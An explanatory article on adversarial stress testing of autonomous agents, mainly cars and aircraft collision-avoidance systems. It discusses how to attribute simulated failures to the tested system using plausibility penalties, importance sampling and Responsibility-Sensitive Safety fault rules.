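# Attributing failures to the system under test in adversarial testing of agents

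## Why a search that rewards any failure finds the wrong ones

Adversarial testing evaluates an agent by searching for situations in which it fails. The agent might be the software that drives a car, a system that keeps aircraft apart, or a language model that answers a company's customers. A search procedure keeps changing the agent's surroundings (where a pedestrian walks, how noisy the sensors are, what a user types) until something goes wrong. Such searches are very good at producing failures, but a particular failure may not be evidence against the agent. Researchers have judged this by several standards, which sometimes lead to different conclusions.

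The *system under test* is the agent whose failures the tester wants to find. The *adversary* is whatever the search controls to make that agent fail, such as another driver, a gust of wind or a prompt. The *failure event* is the outcome the search looks for, such as a collision or a harmful reply. In work on cars and aircraft, the test usually runs in a simulator because real collisions are expensive.

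Testers search for failures because random sampling takes too many runs when failures are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) explains that a tester who samples situations at random needs at least $N$ runs to be reasonably confident that an agent fails less often than once in $N$ runs. A car that may crash at most once in 100 million miles therefore needs at least 100 million test miles. One of the paper's agents, a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand, fell about once in 110,000 runs. The paper's search method used data on which starting postures had toppled earlier, clumsier versions of the agent, tried the most dangerous ones first, and typically found a fall within 33 runs. The median reduction in runs was a factor of 3,100 for the humanoid and 198 for a simulated racing car.

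That adversary has little power because it only picks the starting conditions. Many others act throughout the run, which turns the search into a sequential decision problem. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes adaptive stress testing, a method that looks for the most likely failure. The simulator can be a black box so long as it can reset to a starting state, advance one step given the adversary's action, and report whether the run is over. At each step the adversary sees the state of the simulation and acts, the system under test responds, and the adversary receives a reward. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, then makes the adversary choose well-rewarded actions more often.

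In the barest version the reward is 1 if the run reaches the failure event and 0 if time runs out. Write $E$ for the set of states that count as failure and $\pi$ for the adversary's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Training then looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; P_{\pi}(\text{the run reaches } E \text{ before time } T).$$

Nothing in this expression mentions how well the system under test behaved.

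### What happens when the adversary has too much freedom

*Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. The system under test is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind the vehicle in front, and the adversary drives the vehicle in front. If that vehicle may travel backwards on a highway, no cruise control can be safe, and finding a collision is trivial. The search would find one whether the controller was superb or terrible, so the collision gives the tester no evidence of how good this controller is.

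Rewarding a search for failure alone favours whatever behaviour most reliably ends in failure, which is the behaviour that depends least on what the system under test does. For example, a simulated pedestrian can exploit a flaw in a car's braking only if the flaw exists and the search finds it, but can walk into the car without any such flaw. The reward therefore pushes the search towards the failures that reveal the least about the car. In one crosswalk experiment in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019), all 25 failures that a standard search returned involved a pedestrian approaching a car that had already stopped.

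*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) collects counts from earlier studies of accidents caused by the other vehicles. A manual review attributed 151 of 192 accidents found by the tool AV-Fuzzer to the other vehicles, compared with 10 of 31 for another tool, DriveFuzz. These numbers are second-hand and come from studies with different methods, so they can't be used to rank the tools. They also show that such accidents can happen without a sophisticated adversary. In one of the studies, the other vehicles started at random places and held a constant speed, and they caused all 1,109 accidents.

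*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares four collision generators by the share of their collisions that a model of a careful and competent driver would have avoided. The share was 7.3%, 21.1% and 44.8% for the three generators used for comparison, and 88.7% for the paper's own. Even with the best of the three, more than half of the collisions would have happened to the careful driver too.

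### Two causes for every collision

A small example makes it easier to see what is missing. A car travels at 12 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². With instant braking it stops in $12^2/(2 \times 6) = 12$ m. With a reaction time of 0.5 s it covers another 6 m before the brakes bite, so it stops in 18 m. The adversary controls a pedestrian, the car can't swerve, and the failure event is contact between the two. Consider four runs:

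- (a) The pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, and the car does not brake.
- (b) The pedestrian steps out 14 m ahead, and the car brakes after 0.5 s.
- (c) The pedestrian steps out 5 m ahead, and the car again reacts after 0.5 s.
- (d) The car has stopped, and the pedestrian walks into it.

| Case | Had the car braked at once | Had it braked after 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| (a) 30 m | stops 18 m short | stops 12 m short |
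| (b) 14 m | stops 2 m short | hits at 6.9 m/s |
| (c) 5 m | hits at 9.2 m/s | hits at 12 m/s, before the brakes act |
| (d) already stopped | makes no difference | makes no difference |

The adversary gets the same reward for all four runs, but an engineer would want to hear about (a) immediately and would be annoyed to get a report of (d).

Asking who caused the collision does not sort these cases, because the pedestrian and the car are both causes in every one. Under the usual "but for" test from law, an act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. None of these collisions would have happened without the pedestrian's steps, but the car could have prevented them too. In (a) it only had to brake, and in (b) it had to brake half a second sooner. In (c) no braking from 12 m/s is enough, but a car that approached at 5 m/s would have stopped in 4.6 m even with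 the same delay. In (d) the car could have stopped a couple of metres further back, and the same steps would have missed it.

This is normal in adversarial testing, because a failure usually takes both a particular move by the adversary and a particular response by the system under test. The exception is an adversary that adapts. If the pedestrian follows the car wherever it stops, nothing the car does will help, and the pedestrian is the only cause. Any claim about what would have happened if the car had acted differently must therefore specify whether the adversary repeats its recorded moves or responds to the change.

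Perhaps both are causes, but one to a greater degree. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for the outcome to depend on the act. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive, so each has degree 1. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, reports experiments in which this measure predicted people's judgements about members of a group better than a simple counterfactual test did.

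But the degree of responsibility measures redundancy, meaning the number $k$ of other contributors that would have to drop out before a given one mattered. In both (a) and (d), the pedestrian's conduct and the car's are each already decisive, so $k = 0$ and both get degree 1. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case with the same structure, in which it takes two rocks to shatter a bottle and both throwers have degree 1.

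The tester can get a different number only by deciding beforehand what belongs in the model. If the model of case (c) contains only whether the pedestrian steps out and whether the car brakes at once, the car's late braking gets degree 0, because braking at once would not have prevented the collision. If the model also includes the approach speed, the choice of 12 m/s gets degree 1. Which model is right depends on whether 12 m/s was an acceptable speed on that street, which is the standard the tester was looking for.

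Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and possible alternative actions. They also define a degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations an agent considered possible before acting. This can account for a doctor who could not have known about a drug's side effect. But they point out that a court may care about what the doctor *should* have known, and that has to be supplied to the formula as an input.

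### Four criteria, and where to put them

Attribution therefore needs a further standard, and four are in use. Under the *plausibility* standard, a failure counts against the system under test if the adversary's behaviour is likely enough under a model of the system's operating conditions. Under the *fault* standard, it counts if the system broke a stated rule of proper conduct. Under the *avoidability* standard, it counts if some course of action open to the system would have prevented the failure. Under the *reference agent* standard, it counts if a stand-in would not have failed in the same situation. An *attributable failure* is one that supports a claim about the system under whichever of these standards the tester has stated.

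Case (b) counts against the car if we assume the car could in principle brake instantly, because the collision was then avoidable. It does not count if we compare the car with a reference driver whose reaction time is half a second, because that driver also hits the pedestrian.

Whatever the criterion, a tester also has to decide whether to apply it as a limit on the adversary's actions, a term in the adversary's reward, or a filter on the search results.

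Lipkis and Agogino (2023) say in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that testers must limit an opponent's power to disrupt if they want realistic failures, and that they often do so with a handpicked rule. Such a rule removes some behaviour before the search begins. Suppose the pedestrian may not step out less than 18 m ahead of the moving car. This rules out cases (b) and (c) but not case (d), since the pedestrian can step out at 20 m, wait for the car to stop and then walk into it. And a car that didn't brake at all for anyone who appeared at 14 m would pass, because the search would never test that distance.

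A reward term discourages the behaviour without making it impossible. Qin and colleagues rank the adversary's rules by priority. If the adversary follows all of them, its reward is the margin by which the system under test violated its own specification. If it breaks one, it receives a fixed penalty for that rule and for every rule ranked below it, so it can't make up for breaking an important rule by following minor ones. The penalties are only an incentive, and how well they work depends on the training. A tester can also narrow the definition of failure so that contact with a stationary car earns no reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), an early application of that method to cars, listed a tighter definition as further work.

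Neither device is easy to get right when the adversary reacts to the car. Li and colleagues think that designing one that is dangerous yet always leaves the car a safe way out is as complex as designing a safe autopilot. Lipkis and Agogino worry that when testers steer a search by hand, the expectations they build into it may exclude failures nobody expected.

A filter acts last, on recorded failures. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driving software, requires the other vehicle to begin its manoeuvre far enough away for the tested car to have time to react under normal conditions. After each collision, a program checks the recording against this rule. Collisions that meet it are valid failures; the rest are invalid and are left out of the later analysis. Testers who change their minds about the criterion can sort the same recordings again, but a filter does not redirect the search.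 If Corso and colleagues had filtered out collisions in which pedestrians approach stopped cars, none of their 25 failures would have remained, and they would not have known whether the car could brake.

### Errors in both directions

Li and colleagues call it *false rejection* when a test fails a vehicle for situations beyond its nominal capabilities. False rejection leads engineers to repair what was not broken. If they take case (c) for a defect in the car, they could make it drive at 5 m/s past every pavement, which would make the car worse and may well create new hazards. The mistake can also reach the agent without an engineer reviewing it, because, as Uesato and colleagues note, developers can feed the failures a search finds back into training. An agent that trains on collisions it could not have avoided is penalized whatever it does, and at best learns nothing from them.

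The opposite error is to excuse a real defect. Li and colleagues use the term *false acceptance* for cases where the standard for passing is so loose that success may be luck. Careless attribution has the same effect. For example, a tester might discard every collision in which the pedestrian had no right to be on the road. This rule sensibly removes (d), but it may also remove (a), in which the car had 30 m to spare and never braked.

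The excused defect is probably the harder error to notice. Anyone who opens the recording of (d) can see within seconds that the car was standing still, but a recording that a filter has discarded may never be reviewed.

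## Plausibility: how likely is the adversary's behaviour?

A sufficiently hostile adversary can make almost any driver crash. If an oncoming car swerves across the line at the last moment, even the most careful driver will hit it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) gives this example to explain why it looks for the *most likely* failure rather than just any failure. Oncoming cars seldom swerve like that, so a search that penalises improbable behaviour by the adversary should favour failures that could happen on an ordinary day.

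The search in which all 25 failures involved stopped cars already included such a penalty. To see why it didn't help, we need to look at the penalty and the probability model behind it.

### How the search works

Lee and colleagues call the adversary's choices *disturbances*. At each time $t$ the simulation is in a state $s_t$ and the adversary picks a disturbance $x_t$. The tester supplies a model $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ of how likely each disturbance is in that state, based on data or on expert judgement. The search then looks for

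$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E,$$

where $E$ is again the set of failure states. The likelihoods multiply because the model treats disturbances at different times as independent.

Reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards, so Lee and colleagues take logarithms to turn the product into a sum. On every step before the end, the adversary receives $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, which is lower for less likely disturbances. At the end, it receives a constant $R_E \ge 0$ if the run failed and $-d$ otherwise, where the *miss distance* $d$ measures how far the run was from failing. Almost no run fails early in training, and without $d$ the rewards wouldn't distinguish a near miss from a run in which nothing happened.

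The simulator can still be a black box, but it must now also return the likelihood of each step and the miss distance. Manufacturers often supply software that testers can run but not inspect, so the simulator's internal state may be hidden. Lee and colleagues therefore let the adversary choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator, which determines everything the generator produces. The same seeds always give the same run, so the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying them.

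The solver is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the seeds it has tried. Each run starts at the root of the tree. At every point it has visited before, the algorithm either adds a new seed or picks an old one, preferring seeds that have led to high rewards and seeds it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new point, it finishes the run with random seeds, then uses the total reward to update its estimates along the path. It also saves the best run so far.

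Other solvers can use the same reward. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) lists deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances, and go-explore, an algorithm for problems in which rewards give little guidance. With random seeds, the simulator draws every disturbance from the tester's own model, but a neural network can output any disturbance, so only the reward keeps its choices plausible.

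### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The failure event was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when no instruction was active, and the likelihoods of its choices came from a statistical model of aircraft encounters learned from radar recordings of the national airspace. The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three for later ones.

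The tree search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. It found 25 in 100 encounters between three aircraft, which started on a circle and flew towards its centre. Random sampling, with as much computing time as the tree search, found none in the two-aircraft encounters. When the tree search found no near collision in an encounter, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed one.

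The 18% is a poor guide to how often the system fails in service, because the adversary was trying to bring the aircraft together. Lee and colleagues also cite an evaluation of a later prototype in almost six million simulated encounters from the same statistical model. About 1.7 in 10,000 ended in a near collision.

Several of the failures involved strange flying. In some, a pilot spent the five-second delay manoeuvring against the instruction. In others, two aircraft were flying level at different altitudes until one suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other just before they passed, leaving the system too little time. Lee and colleagues think real pilots fly this way even less often than the model predicts. The real system alerts pilots to nearby traffic well before it gives an instruction, and the simulator left out the effect of those alerts.

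The likelihood term did not keep far-fetched failures out of the results, and could not have, because the search returns the most likely failure it can find in each encounter, however unlikely that failure is. If only far-fetched manoeuvres can bring two aircraft together, the search returns the most likely of them.

### A pedestrian at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The adversary controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The probability model was a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on zero acceleration and zero measurement error, so the most likely behaviour is for a pedestrian to walk straight on at a steady pace, whatever the car is doing.

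The experiment compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning from three starting arrangements. A smaller total penalty means a more plausible collision.

| Start | Penalty, tree search | Penalty, deep learning | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the centre of the car's lane | 131 | 62 | 491 million | 0.8 million |
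| One pedestrian, 4 m from the centre | 38 | 1.7 | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians, one on each side | 161 | 52 | 1.61 billion | 1 million |

Deep learning found the collision with the lower penalty in all three arrangements. In two of them it used less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search needed, as the paper states, but in the middle one it used 43%. Part of tree search's penalty came from tiny measurement errors that it never reduced to zero. Without them, its totals would have been 71, 15 and 104.

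For the pedestrian who starts 4 m away, the penalty is only 1.7 because a pedestrian who simply keeps walking from there gets hit. The car's software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, so it reacted late, and the paper attributes the collision to the car. In the other two arrangements, the pedestrian who was hit had moved towards the car, and the paper attributes the collision to the pedestrian. The penalty and the attribution agree as a tester would hope, since a collision that needs hardly any odd behaviour from the adversary is probably explained by the car. Three arrangements are not much evidence, though, and the agreement depends on where the pedestrians happened to start.

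### What the penalty actually charges for

In the driving studies, the penalty is based on the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an action is from the average action, in standard deviations. For an action $a$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (which records how much the components of the action vary, separately and together), it is

$$M(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}.$$

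When the action is a single number, this is just $|a-\mu|/\sigma$. Corso and colleagues charge the adversary $M$ on each step and describe it as related to the log-probability of the action. It is related, but for a Gaussian the exact relation is

$$\log p(a) = -\tfrac{1}{2}M(a)^2 + \text{constant},$$

so a charge that tracks likelihood has to grow with the square of $M$.

Suppose a pedestrian's acceleration has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares two three-step sequences with the same total change in speed. In $(3,0,0)$, the pedestrian lunges once and then keeps a steady pace. In $(1,1,1)$, the pedestrian speeds up gently. The table also includes the penalty $\log(1+M)$, which the printed formula in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* uses instead of $M$.

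| Sequence | Charge $M$ | Charge $\log(1+M)$ | Charge $M^2/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,0,0)$ | 3 | 1.39 | 4.5 |
| $(1,1,1)$ | 3 | 2.08 | 1.5 |

The log-likelihoods differ by 3, so the gentle sequence is $e^3 \approx 20$ times as likely. A penalty of $M$ is the same for both sequences, and a penalty of $\log(1+M)$ is smaller for the lunge. The discrepancy has no upper limit. For example, a single step of size 10 gets the same penalty under $M$ as ten steps of size 1, although the ten small steps are more than $10^{19}$ times as likely.

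These searches still favour calm pedestrians over wild ones, but they penalise a single violent movement too little. Someone who lunges in front of a car generally leaves it less time to react than someone who speeds up gradually, so the error may push the search towards collisions that the car had little chance of avoiding. Without rerunning these studies, it is hard to say whether the error changed their results. Koren and colleagues recommend a penalty proportional to the log-probability, yet they use $M$ in their crosswalk example.

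One good reason not to use the log of the density directly is that a density, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1. If the standard deviation is 0.1 m/s², the density at the mean is about 4 and its logarithm is about 1.4, so each uneventful step adds 1.4 to the adversary's reward and the adversary does better the longer it delays the collision. If we measure the same acceleration in cm/s², each of those steps subtracts 3.2 instead, and the adversary does better by causing the collision sooner. A penalty of $M^2/2$ avoids this problem because it is zero for the average action in any units.

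### How much weight to give to likelihood

Lee and colleagues intend failure to be the primary goal and likelihood the secondary one. Whether that holds depends on the size of the rewards at the end of the run. Let $L$ be the log-likelihood of the best failing run, and $L_0$ that of the best run without a failure, which misses by $d$. The adversary does better by failing the system when $L + R_E > L_0 - d$, that is, when

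$$L_0 - L < R_E + d.$$

The terminal rewards therefore act as a hidden threshold on plausibility. If $R_E + d$ is 14, the adversary gives up on failures more than about a million times less likely than the uneventful run. In the crosswalk study, the adversary's penalty for missing the pedestrian was 10,000 points plus 1,000 for each metre of distance, while the penalties for the collisions it found were between 1.7 and 161. With penalties this far apart, likelihood still affects how the adversary ranks collisions, but no collision is too unlikely to be worth causing.

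Giving likelihood more weight in the reward may teach the adversary to take only likely actions and never find a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. A tester might then conclude that the car is safe when the adversary had only avoided unlikely actions. Koren and Kochenderfer used go-explore, without any reward for getting close to the pedestrian, to find crosswalk failures in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods couldn't solve.

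The weighting matters again when failures differ in severity. Lee and colleagues treat all near collisions alike. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), which tests the software that predicts an aircraft's path, uses a reward that combines severity with likelihood. The relative weights the tester chooses for the two then determine whether a large but rare error ranks above a small but common one.

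### Learning what is normal from recorded traffic

The Gaussian model of the pedestrian was a guess, and the paper that used it says a more realistic model is needed. Recorded traffic is one source of better models. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024) used it in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* because generators that ignore plausibility produce some bizarre accidents, such as two cars colliding rear to rear.

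They trained two neural networks against each other on recordings of human drivers on a highway and at an intersection. One network drives a simulated car, and the other learns to distinguish its driving from that of the recorded humans. The driving network receives more reward the more human the other network rates its driving. After training, the driving network serves as a *prior*, a model of what a human driver would probably do. For any traffic situation, it gives a probability distribution over accelerations and steering angles.

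A separate adversary then learns to cause collisions, with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{adv}} + w\,R_{\text{nat}}.$$

The term $R_{\text{adv}}$ grows as the adversary's car approaches the tested car, with a bonus of 1 for hitting it and a penalty of 1 for hitting anyone else. The term $R_{\text{nat}}$ measures how human the adversary's driving is. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare the adversary's distribution over actions with the prior's:

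$$R_{\text{nat}} = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{K - \text{KL}}{K},\,0,\,1\right).$$

Here $K$ is a typical value of the divergence at the start of training, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Clipping limits the adversary's penalty for unnatural driving to $w$ per step. Once the divergence reaches $K$, even stranger driving does not increase the penalty, whereas a log-likelihood penalty would keep growing. The tester also still has to use judgement to choose $w$, because the data do not determine it.

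What the prior rates as natural also depends on its training data. When Hao and colleagues collected examples for the prior to imitate, they left out runs that ended early because the car crashed or left the road. This makes sense if the aim is to imitate competent driving. But people who are about to crash often drive differently, so a prior trained this way will probably rate their behaviour as unnatural, even though a car has to share the road with them.

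### Reweighting natural traffic

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) start with natural traffic and disturb it as little as possible, rather than scoring how natural the adversary is. They used recordings of highway driving in Michigan to count how often drivers in each situation changed lanes or chose each of 31 levels of acceleration. Simulated vehicles pick their manoeuvres at random with those frequencies, except at a few critical moments, when the software makes a selected vehicle more likely to do something dangerous.

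This produces far too many crashes, and Feng and colleagues correct for it with *importance sampling*. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a run $x$ in natural traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. If $f(x)$ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, then

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

estimates the crash rate in natural traffic. Suppose that drivers cut in at a certain moment once in 10,000 times, and the test makes them do it once in 10. If nothing else in the run changed, a crash that follows counts as one thousandth of a crash.

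In a 2023 follow-up, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide which dangerous manoeuvre a vehicle should make and when. In 400 m runs on a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in about one run in 310 with the network in use, compared with about one in 6.3 million in natural traffic. After reweighting, the crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment, both overall and for each type of crash. To reach a set precision, the method needed about 91,000 runs on average, compared with 190 million in natural traffic.

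The probability of the most likely failure doesn't give the overall failure rate. Koren and colleagues point out that it gives an upper bound, since every other failure is at most as likely. But this bounds the probability of each individual failure, not of all failures combined. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million, and another kind of failure has 10,000 variants, each half as likely, the second kind will occur about once in 200 runs. Lipkis and Agogino describe the most likely failure as the peak of the distribution of failures, and use the adversary that found it as the starting point for importance sampling. In a runway example where they could calculate the true failure probability as $4.0 \times 10^{-13}$, they estimated $3.3 \times 10^{-13}$ from ten million samples, with a standard error of $1.4 \times 10^{-13}$.

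A reweighted rate can be no more accurate than the model of natural traffic it uses. The 2021 model covers dry highways in daylight, and its vehicles choose their manoeuvres independently of one another. Its accelerations run from −4 to 2 m/s², so no vehicle brakes as hard as the car in the earlier crosswalk example, which braked at 6 m/s². Tests in this traffic would not reveal that a car follows too closely to survive an emergency stop ahead of it, and reweighting can't correct for this because the model never produces such a stop.

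### Likely failures that are nobody's fault, and unlikely ones that are serious

Corso and colleagues based their scenario on the crosswalk study, in which the pedestrian's modelled behaviour doesn't depend on the car. If a car has stopped across the pedestrian's path, the pedestrian's most likely action is to walk straight into it, so the adversary incurs no penalty. If the car has stopped a little short of the path, a slight turn is enough to cause a collision. People on real streets walk round stopped cars, so under a better model these collisions would be unlikely and the adversary would incur a large penalty for them.

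Even a better model would not remove every such case. Children do run out from between parked cars, so a realistic model of a residential street might give a fair probability to case (c) from the earlier example, in which the pedestrian steps out too close for any braking to help. That probability doesn't determine whether the car should have been going more slowly. Feng and colleagues' crash rate doesn't show which car was responsible either, because two equally likely crashes add equally to the rate even if the tested car caused one and another driver forced the other.

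The criterion also goes wrong in the opposite direction, because a tester who discards all very rare failures can discard a real defect. One of the three-aircraft failures is an example. Aircraft with ACAS X exchange messages in pairs to settle which will climb and which will descend. If one aircraft receives conflicting messages from two others, it normally stays level while they fly around it. In these encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages. The system gave them all the same vertical speed to follow, and they closed in on one another without gaining any vertical separation. Lee and colleagues call the situation very rare, but it is a plain defect in the coordination scheme, and the developers already knew about it and were working on a fix.

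Within the search, this failure didn't look especially unlikely. Its probability density was $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $1.0 \times 10^{-16}$ for another three-aircraft failure, in which one aircraft was squeezed between two others and may have had no good way out. The search holds the starting positions fixed and scores only what the pilots do afterwards, so it doesn't account for how rarely three aircraft converge on one point. A failure's plausibility therefore depends on whether the tester includes the probability of the starting conditions, even within a single search and model.

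The probability of a trigger is a poor guide to the size of the defect behind it. Suppose a car fails to brake for someone walking across a motorway at night. Hardly anyone does that, but the car may be failing to detect anyone in dark clothing, in which case the search has found only one of the situations where this matters.

Defenders of the likelihood ranking can reply that it was meant to show engineers which failures to expect, and they need to know that whoever is to blame. For example, the designers of ACAS X could make the system intervene earlier when one aircraft suddenly accelerates towards another, but it would then interrupt many more pilots who were in no danger. Lee and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between collision risk and unnecessary alerts. The right balance depends on how often pilots fly like that, and the designers can choose it without deciding whether the near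 collision was the pilot's failure or the system's.

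## Fault: did the system under test break a rule of proper conduct?

The fault criterion addresses which party was in the wrong, which can't be settled by knowing how likely the collision was. It requires a written standard of proper conduct that is precise enough for a program to apply at every moment of a simulated run.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a standard for road traffic called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which many later testers have adopted. All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems.

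### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

RSS turns the legal duty of care into formulas. That duty requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that no driver can rule out a collision. For example, a car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. They therefore require only that a car never cause an accident and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

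The simplest case is one car following another. A natural first rule is that whoever hits the other from behind is at fault, but this gives the wrong answer if the front car rolls backwards down a hill. RSS instead requires the rear car to keep a distance that would survive a bad case. In that case, the front car suddenly brakes at $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. The rear car keeps accelerating at $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$ for a response time $\rho$, and then brakes at only $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$. Let $v_r$ be the rear car's speed at the start, $u = v_r + a_{\max,\text{accel}}\,\rho$ its speed when it begins to brake, and $v_f$ the front car's speed at the start. The rear car then covers a distance $\ell_r$ before it stops, the front car covers $\ell_f$, and the shortest safe distance $d_{\min}$ is the difference:

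$$\ell_r = \frac{v_r+u}{2}\,\rho + \frac{u^2}{2a_{\min,\text{brake}}}, \qquad \ell_f = \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,\text{brake}}}, \qquad d_{\min} = \max(0,\; \ell_r - \ell_f).$$

The maximum means that a negative difference counts as zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, and the limits are 2 m/s² for acceleration, 4 m/s² for the rear car's braking and 8 m/s² for the front car's. Then

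$$d_{\min} = \frac{20+21}{2}\times 0.5 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} \approx 40.4 \text{ m}.$$

A situation becomes *dangerous* when the distance falls below this value. The *proper response* is what each car must do from then on. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$. After that, it must brake at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or harder until the distance is safe again. The front car only has to avoid braking harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$.

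RSS defines a safe sideways distance similarly. Two cars can collide only if they are too close in both directions, so a moment is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The distance that became unsafe last determines the proper response. If two cars are driving side by side and one drifts towards the other, the sideways distance became unsafe last, so the drifting car must stop moving sideways. The other car has nothing to correct because it is already driving straight. But if the first car keeps drifting, the other car must brake or swerve if it can do so without causing another accident.

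Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone always responds properly, nobody collides. This makes RSS useful for attribution, because it implies that when two cars in plain view of each other collide, at least one of them responded improperly. Under RSS, any car that did so is responsible.

The implication can fail when something blocks the view. Suppose one car follows another at a safe distance, and the front car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stopped vehicle. The following car may have no time to stop and no room to swerve. RSS doesn't require it to allow for a stopped vehicle there, because a front driver who followed the rules would have braked much earlier. The front driver broke the rules but isn't part of the collision, so the collision has no clearly responsible party.

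### Judging the four collisions

For collisions with pedestrians, responsibility under RSS also depends on who has priority. At a crossing where the car has a green light, the car has priority and may proceed as if people on the pavement will stay there. If someone steps out while the car is at a safe distance, the car must brake, under the rule that "right of way is given, not taken". If the distance is already unsafe when the person steps out, the car is not responsible for the collision.

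We can apply this to the four runs from the first section, in which a car travels at 12 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s². We assume that the car has priority and does not accelerate during the response time.

| Case | Response time 0.5 s (safe distance 18 m) | Response time 0 (safe distance 12 m) |
|---|---|---|
| (a) steps out at 30 m, car never brakes | car at fault | car at fault |
| (b) steps out at 14 m, car brakes after 0.5 s | car not at fault | car at fault |
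| (c) steps out at 5 m, car brakes after 0.5 s | car not at fault | car not at fault |
| (d) walks into the stopped car | car not at fault | car not at fault |

The car is at fault in (a) even though the pedestrian had no right to be on the road. The verdict on (b) depends entirely on the response time. The verdict on (c) depends on the type of street. On a residential road, where pedestrians have priority under RSS, a car must be able to stop half a metre short of a visible pedestrian standing in the road. If (c) took place on such a road and the pedestrian was already visible, the car may have been at fault for driving at 12 m/s.

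### Rewarding only the car's own failures

Corso and colleagues built RSS into the reward of adaptive stress testing. Let $f_{\text{imp}}(\tau)$ be the fraction of time steps in a run $\tau$ at which the car responded improperly, and let $f_{\text{crit}}$ be a threshold that the tester chooses, at least 0 and below 1. A collision now counts as a failure only if the fraction is above the threshold:

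$$E_{\text{RSS}} = \{\tau \in E \;:\; f_{\text{imp}}(\tau) > f_{\text{crit}}\}.$$

The adversary's reward becomes

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \in E_{\text{RSS}},\\ -\alpha - \beta f_{\text{imp}}(\tau) & \text{if } s \notin E_{\text{RSS}} \text{ and } t \ge T,\\ -M(a \mid s) & \text{if } s \notin E_{\text{RSS}} \text{ and } t < T, \end{cases}$$

where $M$ is the penalty for unlikely actions described in the previous section. In the original reward, the second line contained the distance between the car and the pedestrian instead of $f_{\text{imp}}$, with $\alpha = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 1{,}000$.

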